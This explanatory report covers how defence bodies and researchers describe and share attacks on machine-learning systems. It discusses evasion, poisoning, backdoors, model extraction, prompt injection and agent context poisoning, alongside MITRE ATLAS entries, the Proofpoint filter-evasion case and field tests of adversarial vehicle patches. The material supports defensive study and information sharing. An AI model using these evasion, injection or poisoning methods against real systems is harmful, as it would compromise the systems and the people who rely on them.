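# How defence agencies, universities and allies share methods of attacking and defending machine learning

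## What are tactics, techniques and procedures for attacking machine learning?

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Designers choose the form of a model, and training then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not. Anyone who can tamper with the examples, or find inputs that training did not prepare the model for, has some control over the result. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field by attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems. It also includes in the field the design of systems that withstand attack, a property it calls robustness.

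Armed forces have an interest in both attacking and defending machine learning. They need to protect the systems they use to find people and objects in imagery and to predict when aircraft need maintenance, and their opponents have systems worth attacking. Alhajjar (2022) adds in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, that the danger is greatest on contested ground, where commanders most want to use machines instead of soldiers but the enemy controls much of what sensors detect.

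Defence and intelligence bodies usually document attacks on machine learning as "tactics, techniques and procedures", or TTPs. The phrase comes from military doctrine, and its meaning changed when it was adopted in computer security.

### A military phrase with a second meaning

The U.S. Army's *ADP 1-01* (2019), the manual that explains how Army doctrine fits together, defines a tactic as "the employment and ordered arrangement of forces in relation to each other". The manual's example is a force that advances to find the enemy, with a security element ahead of the main body. A technique is a way of doing a task that leaves room for judgment, such as bounding overwatch, in which part of a unit moves while another part covers it. Unlike a technique, a procedure is a fixed series of steps that soldiers must perform the same way in all circumstances, such as the nine-line request for medical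 evacuation.

Cyber defenders use the same three words differently, to describe how intruders behave. In 2013 MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, began ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do inside computer networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, such as to obtain passwords, and a technique as the "how". A procedure is the specific way an intruder carried out a technique, and the catalogue records procedures from real cases. NIST's glossary entry *Tactics Techniques and Procedures* treats the three as levels of detail in describing an actor's behaviour, with tactics the most general.

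Two of the words have therefore changed meaning. "Tactic" used to mean an arrangement of forces and now means a purpose. "Procedure" used to mean an instruction written in advance for one's own side and now means a record of what somebody else did. In *Just what are "tactics"?*, Bejtlich (2020), a security writer and service-academy graduate, objects to the first change. He argues that tactics are how leaders reach goals, not the goals themselves, and that MITRE should have written "goal" or "objective". He concedes that the misuse does little harm to the catalogue's content, but complains that MITRE presents ATT&CK as a common language while using a central word differently from soldiers, ice hockey coaches and marketing departments.

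Adversarial machine learning (AML) uses these terms as cybersecurity does, largely because of MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base that applies ATT&CK's structure to attacks on AI systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, a technique is a general method of reaching that goal, and a procedure is a specific way of carrying out the technique. An infantry officer and a security analyst discussing "tactics" for defeating a drone's camera may still mean different things by the word.

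### The main kinds of attack

**Evasion** means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, demonstrates this with a photograph of a university building. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, it labelled the image a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence.

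**Poisoning** happens earlier, when attackers manipulate the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. They can do this without breaking into a system. Lohn describes attackers releasing harmless programs that resemble their future malware, so that an antivirus model trained on the files it encounters learns to classify the whole family as safe. A **backdoor**, or trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

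Other attacks extract information from a model. In **model extraction**, an attacker records enough of a model's inputs and outputs to build a close copy. Lohn says a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough, and considers the copy dangerous mainly because it makes every other attack easier to prepare. **Model inversion** recovers traces of what the model learned. For example, an attacker with a person's name and access to a face-recognition system can start from a random image and keep the small changes that raise the system's confidence in a match, until the image resembles that person. A related attack, **membership inference**, reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on classified material, any of these leaks could matter more than a wrong answer.

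**Prompt injection** is a newer attack, aimed at the language models behind chatbots. These models receive their owner's instructions and outside material both as text, so an attacker can write text that the model treats as an instruction. In the indirect version, the attacker places the text in a web page or document that the model will later read, rather than entering it directly. The model may then leak a secret or, if it can use tools, carry out an action for the attacker. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists prompt injection as one of eleven attack types and includes in it "jailbreaks", which get a model to ignore its restrictions.

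### What the attacker knows

How well any of this works depends on access. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack the attacker has no access to the internals. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, splits the black-box case in two. He keeps the name for attackers who can at least feed the model inputs and watch what comes out, perhaps because they have captured a sealed device or can query a remote service. Attackers who can only guess at how the other side built its model face what he calls a hidden box. (He also uses "counter-AI" for testing and defending one's own systems, where the word more often means using AML against an opponent's.)

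An attacker without access to the target model can train or download a similar one, known as a surrogate or proxy model, and design the attack against that. The attack may then work on the target too, because attacks built on one model tend to work on others, a property called transfer. In a face recognition test reported by Bastian, the evaluators treated one neural network as the deployed system and a second, of a different design, as the attacker's proxy. They trained the two on separate portions of a face dataset. Over 100,000 image pairs, attacks made on the proxy substantially degraded the other network's performance.

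The set-up made the attack easier, since both networks did the same job and learned from parts of the same collection, and a real opponent could not count on either. Attacks also transfer more easily when the aim is to cause any error rather than a specific one. Lohn expected his doctored photograph to fool other classifiers in some way, but making them all label it a triceratops would be much harder without access to the models. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the target.

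### One attack at three levels

Suppose an army wants to hide a vehicle from software that searches aerial images. The tactic is concealment from the classifier. One technique is to place a printed pattern, known as an adversarial patch, on the vehicle. The procedure specifies how large the pattern is, where it goes, and which surrogate model its designers optimise it against.

Disclosing that the tactic is to hide vehicles reveals almost nothing, since every army does this and a tarpaulin serves the same purpose. The tactic can also be carried out with several techniques. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) sorts the published methods into changes too slight to notice, local patches, and designs that alter the vehicle's whole appearance. It also notes that camouflage developed in simulation may be poorly suited to real scenes.

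The procedure is the difficult part. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patterns on a computer against a detector trained to find cars from overhead, then printed them and tested them outdoors in three placements. The placement that worked best on the computer was not the one that held up best outdoors. Simulating weather during the design stage, which was expected to make the patterns more robust, did not necessarily help. ("Transfer" in the title means from computer to field, not from one model to another.) Someone who knows only that printed patterns can hide vehicles would still have to learn these details.

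Woo and Lee also assumed full white-box knowledge of the detector to measure the worst case, so they needed no surrogate model. An army facing a foreign drone would probably need one. Its attack would then have to transfer from the surrogate to the drone's detector, and still work despite any problems in printing the pattern and viewing it from the air.

The same case shows how much the meaning of "procedure" has changed. The crew's procedure would be a card in the cab with instructions for fixing the pattern in place, whereas an analyst on the other side would use the word for whatever they could reconstruct from a captured vehicle.

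### What there is to share

"Sharing a TTP" can mean sharing anything from a definition to a working attack tool. The table orders these roughly by how much a hostile reader would gain. Two of the rows mention a red team, which is a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

| Item | In the vehicle case | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Agreed meanings for "evasion" and "patch" | Anyone who writes reports, standards or contracts |
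| Description of a technique | Printed patterns can hide vehicles from aerial detectors | Planners, buyers of AI systems, researchers |
| Signs that an attack is under way | A detector's confidence collapses on vehicles that a person can plainly see | Operators and analysts on watch |
| Mitigation | Training on images of patterned vehicles, or a check against a second sensor | Developers and the contractors who maintain the system |
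| Test data | Images of vehicles with and without patterns | Test agencies, red teams, university laboratories |
| Working attack code | Software that designs the pattern | Red teams and researchers, and attackers short of skill or time |
| Known weaknesses of a named system | The conditions in which a particular drone's detector fails | The system's owner and maker, allies who fly it, and its enemies |

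Even the harmless top level, the list of attack types, is unfinished. Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their eleven attack types with the NIST and ATLAS lists and found gaps in both. ATLAS had a counterpart for "code injection" but not for "prompt stealing", and NIST had one for "prompt stealing" but not for "code injection". NIST also gave model poisoning three identifiers. Two agencies that counted the same incidents under different schemes could therefore report different totals.

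Warning signs of an attack go out of date faster than descriptions of techniques. *What's in a name?* (2017), an essay on the terminology by the security firm SpecterOps, argues that on ordinary networks, a defender who blocks one intrusion tool has blocked only a procedure, and the intruder can continue the same technique with another tool. The same reasoning suggests that an alarm tuned to one printed pattern will miss the next one, but an analyst who knows that such patterns exist can look more closely at any suspicious gap. Signs of attack are therefore useful mainly if they are shared quickly. Sharing them also carries a risk, because an attacker who sees a list of what defenders watch for learns what to avoid.

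Sharing details of mitigations carries a similar risk. In an assessment of a system that analyses public text, Bastian reports that integrity checks such as spell-checking reduced attacks by 74 per cent, and that adversarial training, in which the model also learns from manipulated examples, reduced them by 83 per cent. Colleagues can use these figures to choose defences, but an opponent can learn from them that roughly a sixth to a quarter of attempts may still get through. Sharing test data can also help an opponent, because images from a real military sensor show what that sensor sees and could be used to train a surrogate model.

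Attack code's position near the bottom of the table is debatable. Generic code is already widely available. Lohn and his helpers produced many versions of the triceratops attack in one afternoon, none longer than 20 lines, and Bastian's briefing included a demonstration of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library that then held 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. Keeping such code secret would hinder students more than armies. The case for secrecy is stronger for code already fitted to a particular target, because it contains the answers to the procedural questions that Woo and Lee had to go outdoors to settle, and it overlaps with the last row of the table.

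### Why a weak model is unlike a software bug

Ordinary software security has a routine for that last row, but it doesn't suit AML findings well. Whoever finds a software flaw tells the vendor, the vendor issues a patch, and publishing the flaw afterwards does limited harm to anyone who has installed the patch.

The success of an attack on machine learning is often statistical, whereas many software bugs are either present in a given version of a program or absent. A printed pattern lowers a detector's confidence by an amount that may change with the light, distance and angle of view, so a useful report has to give the attack's success rate and the conditions in which it was measured. For the same reason, a tester who sees the attack fail once cannot conclude that the system is safe.

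A weakness found in one model may also affect others, so the person who finds it may have no single vendor to notify. A faulty software library can likewise affect many products, but an engineer can list the products that contain it. Attacks can transfer between models that share no code, and the only sure way to learn whether a given system is affected is to test it.

Lohn, writing in 2020, compares machine-learning weaknesses to hardware flaws, which are notoriously hard to fix once the equipment is in use. A defence may stop attackers who keep the average change per pixel small but do nothing against those who limit the largest change instead, and retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack on it. Defences have advanced since then, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still listed theoretical limits on robustness among the field's main challenges and described the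 shortcomings of widely used mitigations.

Much of the practical protection therefore lies outside the model. In Lohn's example, stickers make a car's camera misread a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, but the car still stops because its laser has detected crossing traffic. The equivalent for the aerial detector might be a radar, or a person who checks the images before anyone acts on them. Operators and commanders, rather than the people who maintain the software, decide whether to add such safeguards, so they also need to know about the weakness. Until a better model arrives, the owner may be able to do no more than warn crews not to rely on the detector alone, and that warning would be useful to an enemy.

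## How is an attack on an AI system written down so that others can use it?

Until 2020, researchers described their attacks on machine-learning systems in academic papers, company blogs or conference talks, each in their own words. In October of that year, MITRE, Microsoft and other partners published a common format, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Two Six Labs, a research company that took part, lists the other partners, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus, the University of Toronto and Cardiff University. The list includes no armed service or intelligence agency, but two of the partners do much of their work for the US government. These are MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the Department of Defense sponsors.

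MITRE relaunched the matrix in June 2021 as ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK. Reusing them made sense because an intruder who wants to reach a model often has to get into an ordinary computer network first. Of the two tactics found only in ATLAS, "AI Model Access" covers what access the attacker has to the model, from sending queries to a public service to holding the model's parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a surrogate or building a backdoor.

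The catalogue has grown a great deal since then. The table's September 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 figures for tactics, techniques and case studies come from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security-training company CyberDefenders, and the figure for mitigations comes from EC-Council, a certification body.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Techniques plus sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
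|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 47 | none listed | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 170 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE added 24 case studies to ATLAS in the eight months to May 2026, more than in the previous four years. This probably reflects a change in how MITRE works more than a surge in attacks. ATLAS used to have two major updates a year. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that it now has monthly releases and an easier process for outside submissions. They also credit Secure AI, a project in which companies help write the entries. Participants include Microsoft, several banks and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

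### What an entry contains

A technique's entry has an identifier, a description, the tactics it serves and the mitigations that counter it. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps. Each step lists a tactic and a technique, then describes what the attacker did. These descriptions are the "procedures" of ATLAS, and since MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release each technique's page has also displayed them as examples. ATLAS therefore has no separate catalogue of procedures, and anyone who wants that level of detail has to read the case studies.

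In September 2025 MITRE added a "technique maturity" field, which grades the evidence that a technique works. "Feasible" means it has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked on a realistic system in a red-team exercise or similar demonstration. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The grades matter because the cases differ. The printed patterns that Woo and Lee tested outdoors would count as feasible, or at most demonstrated, by these definitions. A fraud that Liaghati and Baker (2024) describe in a MITRE briefing clearly counts as real. Two people in China used faked video to pass the face check on a local government's tax system, sent invoices through a shell company, and stole $77 million.

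A low grade is weak evidence of safety, however, particularly for military systems. An army that has learned to defeat an enemy's detector has a strong reason to keep the method secret until it needs it, so a technique could stay at "feasible" in a public catalogue for years after somebody had it ready for use.

### The 2025 and 2026 additions on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser or an email account, and carry out a task over many steps. The September 2025 release, which MITRE prepared with the security company Zenity, added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents or the data services they use. In "AI Agent Context Poisoning", for example, an attacker plants text in an agent's memory or in a running conversation to affect what the agent does later. Other entries cover finding out which tools an agent has, stealing the passwords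 in its settings, and sending data out through its own tools.

These entries describe prompt injection and its consequences in much finer steps than before. A defender can use them to work out what an attacker who has hijacked an agent could reach next.

In February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight. The team mapped the observed behaviour to ATLAS techniques and drew the attacks as a flow to find the techniques attackers rely on, which it calls chokepoint techniques. Blocking a step that several attacks share helps against more attacks than blocking a step only one uses, but analysts can look for shared steps only once the attacks are described in the same terms.

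Besides describing attacks on AI systems, MITRE has begun to write playbooks for imitating them. Cunningham and Dotter report that these start with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to release supporting code publicly and to connect the playbooks to Caldera, its software for imitating intruders. Defenders could use these to test their own systems, but attackers could also use the public code.

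### One record, field by field

In 2019 researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security showed they could get around Proofpoint's email filter, Email Protection. The filter gave each email a spam score that was visible in the email's header. The researchers collected these scores, used them to train a copy of the scoring model, and studied the copy to learn what wording scored well. They then wrote emails that the real filter scored favourably. In the terms of the previous section, this is model extraction followed by evasion, with the copy as the surrogate.

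MITRE's record of the case, which PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces, has these main fields:

| Field | Content | How another defender could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and number | ProofPoint Evasion, AML.CS0008 | To refer to the case without ambiguity |
| Type | Exercise | To see that researchers, rather than criminals, carried it out |
| Target | ProofPoint Email Protection System | To check whether they run the same product |
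| Actor | Researchers at Silent Break Security | To find the people who know the details |
| Steps | Five: one under Discovery, one under AI Model Access, two under AI Attack Staging, one under Impact | To ask at which step their own monitoring would notice |
| Linked vulnerability | CVE-2019-20634 | To find the severity rating and the vendor's reply |

The link in the last row leads to a different catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each known software flaw a number. MITRE runs it for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* dates from 30 March 2020 and rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. An attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without logging in, but the attack is complex. The rating includes a slight loss of confidentiality, because information about the model leaks out,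 but no loss of integrity. The score therefore does not reflect the malicious emails that the filter would then let through, although the record's description names them as the attacker's goal.

A person can read this record easily, but a program would have more trouble because the fields for vendor, product and version all contain "n/a". Proofpoint's name appears only in the written description and the web links. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) does name the product, and files the flaw under CWE-697, "incorrect comparison", a category meant for ordinary programming errors. AVID, a volunteer-run database of AI vulnerabilities, files the same case as an "adversarial example". Neither label indicates that the attack began with copying the model.

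Proofpoint disputed how far the finding reached. In Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company accepts that all versions of Email Protection are affected, but says that the engine in question only detects spam, not viruses or other malware. Most customers also use a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from a batch of collected scores would not match it. Proofpoint adds that it updates its spam rules every five minutes. It advises customers to block messages to non-existent addresses, since the error replies could reveal scores, and says they may also remove the scores from headers altogether. (The heading of Proofpoint's web page transposes two digits of the identifier, a slip that a person will spot and a search program may not.)

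Proofpoint had an interest in making the problem look small, and customers cannot easily check how many others use the newer engine. Its reply is still the most practical of these documents, because customers can learn from it which settings expose them and how to change those settings. The CVE record links to the reply, but someone who read only the ATLAS case study would understand the attack and have little idea whether their own mail was at risk.

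### How NIST's taxonomy differs

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, covers much of the same material but has a different purpose. It sorts attacks by the kind of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. It provides definitions drawn largely from research literature, but no library of cases.

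NIST's taxonomy would put the Proofpoint attack under two headings, because it lists model extraction among attacks on privacy and treats evasion separately. ATLAS records both in one sequence, showing that the extraction led to the evasion. NIST's definitions would probably be more useful to someone writing a contract or a test standard, who needs "evasion" to mean one thing throughout, while someone investigating an incident needs the sequence. CyberDefenders similarly recommends ATLAS for techniques and cases and NIST for vocabulary.

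Both bodies accept that their lists may be incomplete. Researchers at the network-equipment company Cisco note that NIST does not present its terms as exhaustive. A defence agency that uses both lists will have to maintain its own mapping between them, and matching names alone will not be enough, given the mismatches that Kiribuchi and colleagues found.

### Reports that stay private

Everything in ATLAS is public, so a company that wants to warn others without publicly admitting to a breach needs a different channel. MITRE opened one, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, in October 2024. MITRE (2024) says that anyone can report an attack or accident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership in a "trusted community" that receives the pooled data.

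According to Liaghati and Baker, a report reaches MITRE under a data-sharing agreement and goes into a protected database. MITRE can anonymise it and pass it to members, who may also see trends across many incidents. Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, told the trade publication IT Brew that MITRE removes identifying details so that companies need not fear for their reputations. She adds in the article, *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), that the form has few required fields, to make reporting easier.

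None of these accounts explains how MITRE decides what would identify a victim. This is hard to judge for attacks on machine learning. A report on a stolen password could come from almost anyone, but few organisations run a model that finds vehicles in radar images, so a description detailed enough to help other owners may reveal which one was attacked. Removing that detail makes the report safer to send but less useful. The short form can also make reports less useful, since submitters can leave out the technical facts that an analyst would most want.

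The reports follow a standard machine-readable format. MITRE based the form on a "STIX 2.1 bundle", according to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024). STIX, or Structured Threat Information Expression, is a format that security tools already use to exchange information about intruders. A bundle is a file containing a set of objects, each with a type and an identifier, and further objects that record how they are related.

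The format determines much of the conversion, though Colter and colleagues do not describe the steps. They want reports to cover the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. For the Proofpoint case, one object could represent the researchers, another the vulnerability, and others the techniques. Relationship objects would then record that the researchers used each technique and that a technique targeted the vulnerability. Security software can search thousands of such files for the same technique, which it could not do reliably with written reports.

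STIX 2.1 has no standard object type for a trained model or a training set, so whoever writes the bundle has to describe a model as a file or software, or define an extension that the recipient's tools may not support. MITRE has, however, solved the problem of naming techniques. It published ATLAS as STIX data and combined it with ATT&CK data, so one tool can display an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with a poisoned model.

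It is unclear how much organisations use the incident-sharing scheme. Cunningham and Dotter's May 2026 review of the project counts new techniques, mitigations and case studies, but gives no figure for incidents shared or members admitted. The dashboard in Liaghati and Baker's briefing is a mock-up, marked "notional". The briefing also says that more than 150 organisations are "engaged" in ATLAS, but that includes users of its tools and does not show who submits incidents. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025), which sets out MITRE's plan for 2025, made faster incident sharing one of four aims, so the scheme still had support then.

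### Labels that limit onward sharing

A recipient also has to know who else may see a report. Security teams settle this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that an international association of incident-response teams, FIRST, maintains. The current version has these labels:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** lets them share within their own organisation, with people who need to know.
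- **TLP:AMBER** extends that to the organisation's clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within the wider security community, but not in public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit. CISA (2024) says that sources may use it for information with "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse".

Suppose an air force finds that its drone's detector fails in certain light. It might give the measurements to the manufacturer's engineers as TLP:RED, send the squadrons that fly the drone a warning marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and publish a general account of the technique as TLP:CLEAR. In STIX, each object can have its own marking, so the technique can be marked for wide release and the victim's name restricted within the same bundle.

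Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels rely on custom and trust. A recipient who ignores one may lose access to future reports, but ignoring it is not in itself an offence. TLP is separate from government classification, and a label of any colour does not make it lawful to pass on classified information. In practice, TLP can govern only information that a government has already decided it may share outside classified channels.

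### Gaps in the catalogue

MITRE (2023) says ATLAS is based on real-world observations and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. This keeps speculation out, but an entry appears only after an attack or experiment has taken place and someone has been willing to describe it. Membership of the MITRE centre that runs Secure AI is limited to non-governmental organisations, which can report attacks on banks and chatbots but mostly have never operated a missile-warning sensor. The monthly releases and MITRE's new "rapid response" reports shorten the delay before an attack is listed, but they don't cover attacks that nobody reports.

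ATLAS has also been criticised for gaps in its coverage. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) marks it "no" for systems with several agents or tools, "no" for systems that handle several kinds of data, and "partial" for supply chains. Some of these marks seem harsh, because the report was published in December 2025, three months after MITRE had added agent techniques to ATLAS, and ATLAS already had cases involving faces, emails and text. Cisco's own framework, which the report promotes, gets "yes" in every row. The comparison is a fair reason to check ATLAS against one's own systems, but not a sufficient basis for choosing which list to use.

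Cisco's researchers count 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques but do not try to count procedures, because these are too numerous and change too quickly. Woo and Lee's outdoor tests suggest that much of the useful knowledge is in the procedures.

The most practical objection to ATLAS is that it contains little that a security tool can check for automatically. Defenders of ordinary networks exchange "indicators of compromise" for this purpose, such as the addresses intruders use or the fingerprints of their files. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, rates ATLAS among the most mature sources available but finds few documented indicators for AI. It lists four file fingerprints and five internet addresses as examples for malicious models.

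Those fingerprints are also easy to defeat. The usual kind, a cryptographic hash, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so an attacker who adjusts one parameter of a malicious model gets a file whose hash is not on any list. Krawczyk and colleagues propose similarity hashing instead. A program converts features of the model, such as its structure and parameters, into a short string of ones and zeros, so that similar models get similar strings. It then counts the positions at which two strings differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position, which would suggest that one model is a modified copy of the other.

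Malware analysts already use related methods, but Krawczyk and colleagues leave the testing of AI-specific indicators to future work. Somebody would have to set the maximum distance that counts as a match. Many harmless models are small modifications of the same popular original, so a threshold loose enough to catch altered copies of a malicious model could also flag harmless models based on the same original.

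Even a good threshold would help only where the attacker leaves a model or a data file behind. An attacker who rewords an email or prints a pattern on a vehicle leaves neither. The best evidence in those cases is a log of the model's inputs and outputs, and ATLAS lists such logging as a mitigation, on Intel's advice. CyberDefenders says that most security teams do not yet log queries to their models. Someone must also agree that the event belongs in a catalogue. Colter and colleagues describe how attackers exploited a weakness in Ray, a program for running AI workloads, for seven months from 2023. Security scans left the weakness out because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Colter and colleagues put the cost of the hijacked computers at almost $1 billion.

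## How much does an attacker gain from knowing the model and the method?

Attackers can read a public catalogue such as ATLAS as easily as defenders can. How much that helps them depends on what else they need to know, and on how well attacks developed against one model work against another.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND tested how much an attacker's knowledge matters by attacking a small image classifier under five conditions. The classifier sorted tiny pictures into ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks, and got 73 per cent right. The conditions differed in what the attacker knew about the classifier's parameters, training data and architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. Attackers without the model built a surrogate and relied on attacks developed against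 it also working on the real classifier. The experiment was designed so that attackers who had to guess the architecture always guessed wrong.

| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 | 8% | Design the attack |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% | Train a surrogate as well |
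| Architecture only | 58 | 15% | Collect and label data, then train a surrogate |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% | Guess the architecture, then train a surrogate |
| None of these | 55 | 18% | All of the above |

Random guessing among ten equally common objects would be 10 per cent accurate. The attacker who knew nothing still reduced the classifier's accuracy to slightly above that level, doing about 85 per cent as much damage as the attacker who knew everything.

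The differences between the rows show how much hiding each piece of information helped the defender. Hiding the parameters from an attacker who had the data and the architecture saved 2 points. Hiding the architecture as well saved another 6, and hiding the data instead saved 5. On these numbers, hiding the architecture helps at least as much as hiding the data, yet Zhang and colleagues advise the Department of Defense to protect parameters and training data first.

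The advice probably reflects the time and money an attacker would need to work without the secret information. An attacker who knows that a system recognises images can guess the general type of network, because developers tend to settle on similar designs. Labelled military images can't be guessed, so an attacker who has none must gather and label them. Stealing a copy of the model would save the attacker even the work of training one. In this test, secrecy mostly made the attacker's work slower and more expensive, and did little to keep the classifier usable.

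Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case. They chose a simple network because it trains quickly, and they let the attacker alter every pixel digitally. They suspect that the attacker's surrogate closely resembled the target because the pictures were so uniform. When they blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target kept 20 per cent accuracy under attack instead of 18. Blurring is a small change, since an army's pictures of its own vehicles would differ from a foreign drone's in much more than sharpness. They recommend that the Department repeat the measurements on models it actually uses.

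### Attacks that did not transfer

Commercial cars are a harder test of transfer because their makers keep the sign-recognition models secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced published attacks that hide a traffic sign from a camera. On research models, their success rates were close to or above the original ones. They then tried the attacks on four car models from leading brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

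Part of the explanation lies outside the model, in how these cars remember a sign from when they detect it until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work whenever the camera might detect the sign. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

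The memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection is enough. The RAND study covers only attempts to hide things and leaves decoys to future work. If a military tracker also retains its detections, decoys could be considerably easier than concealment, and RAND's reassuring results would not apply to them.

The two combinations that worked against the cars did so every time, although the original paper for one of them had reported a transfer rate below 20 per cent. An attacker could not have predicted from the literature which two would work. Someone who can buy the car can try all 30 combinations and keep those two, but few attackers can do the same with a foreign drone. A short list of what works against that drone would be more useful to them than descriptions of every published attack.

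Attacks still seem to transfer well between research models. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers printed altered traffic signs on A4 paper and photographed them from various distances and angles. The attacks succeeded less often but still transferred between models. Together with the car tests, this suggests that RAND found only a small gap between attackers with full knowledge and those with none because the attackers' and defenders' models were so alike. Secrecy probably protects a finished product more than the table implies, because its designers made choices that no outsider knows about.

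### Printed patterns seen from the air

An attacker who knows the model perfectly still has to get the attack in front of the sensor. For RAND's field trials, a drone photographer filmed a Jeep driving through high desert and dense foliage, with and without printed patterns, from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Zhang and colleagues had full knowledge of the three detectors they used. On a computer, the patterns cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they stopped working when the drone flew above roughly 100 feet (30 metres). Even at about that height, the detectors in RAND's examples still found the Jeep, but marked it as two objects.

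The trial was flawed because two of the detectors were not designed for desert conditions, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even when it carried no pattern. But the effect of height has a simple cause, which Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) quantify in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Their pattern is 2 metres wide and 256 dots across. In an image where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the pattern spans about 36 pixels, so each pixel merges roughly seven dots across the pattern's width and the fine detail never reaches the detector.

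Zhang and colleagues conclude that at realistic surveillance distances a pattern might have to be as large as a football field, which is too large for anything that moves. They add that even if a pattern worked in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. That calculation assumes 30 frames a second and independent errors. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

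Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions. Woo and Lee filmed their printed patterns from about 40 and 60 metres, above the height at which RAND's patterns had stopped working, and the detector's average confidence still fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal. The roof pattern measured only about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. This weakens the case for RAND's height limit, at least for one older detector and three cars. In the field, Woo and Lee measured the loss of confidence, not how often the detector missed a vehicle, so their results do not show that the cars would have escaped notice.

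Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that imitated a drone's height. None of the 21 attempts within the range they had simulated succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that result rules out only success rates above 13.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the trial does not show whether the attack works. The evidence may be weaker still, because the 21 photographs came from only seven poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the result rules out only success rates above about 35 per cent.

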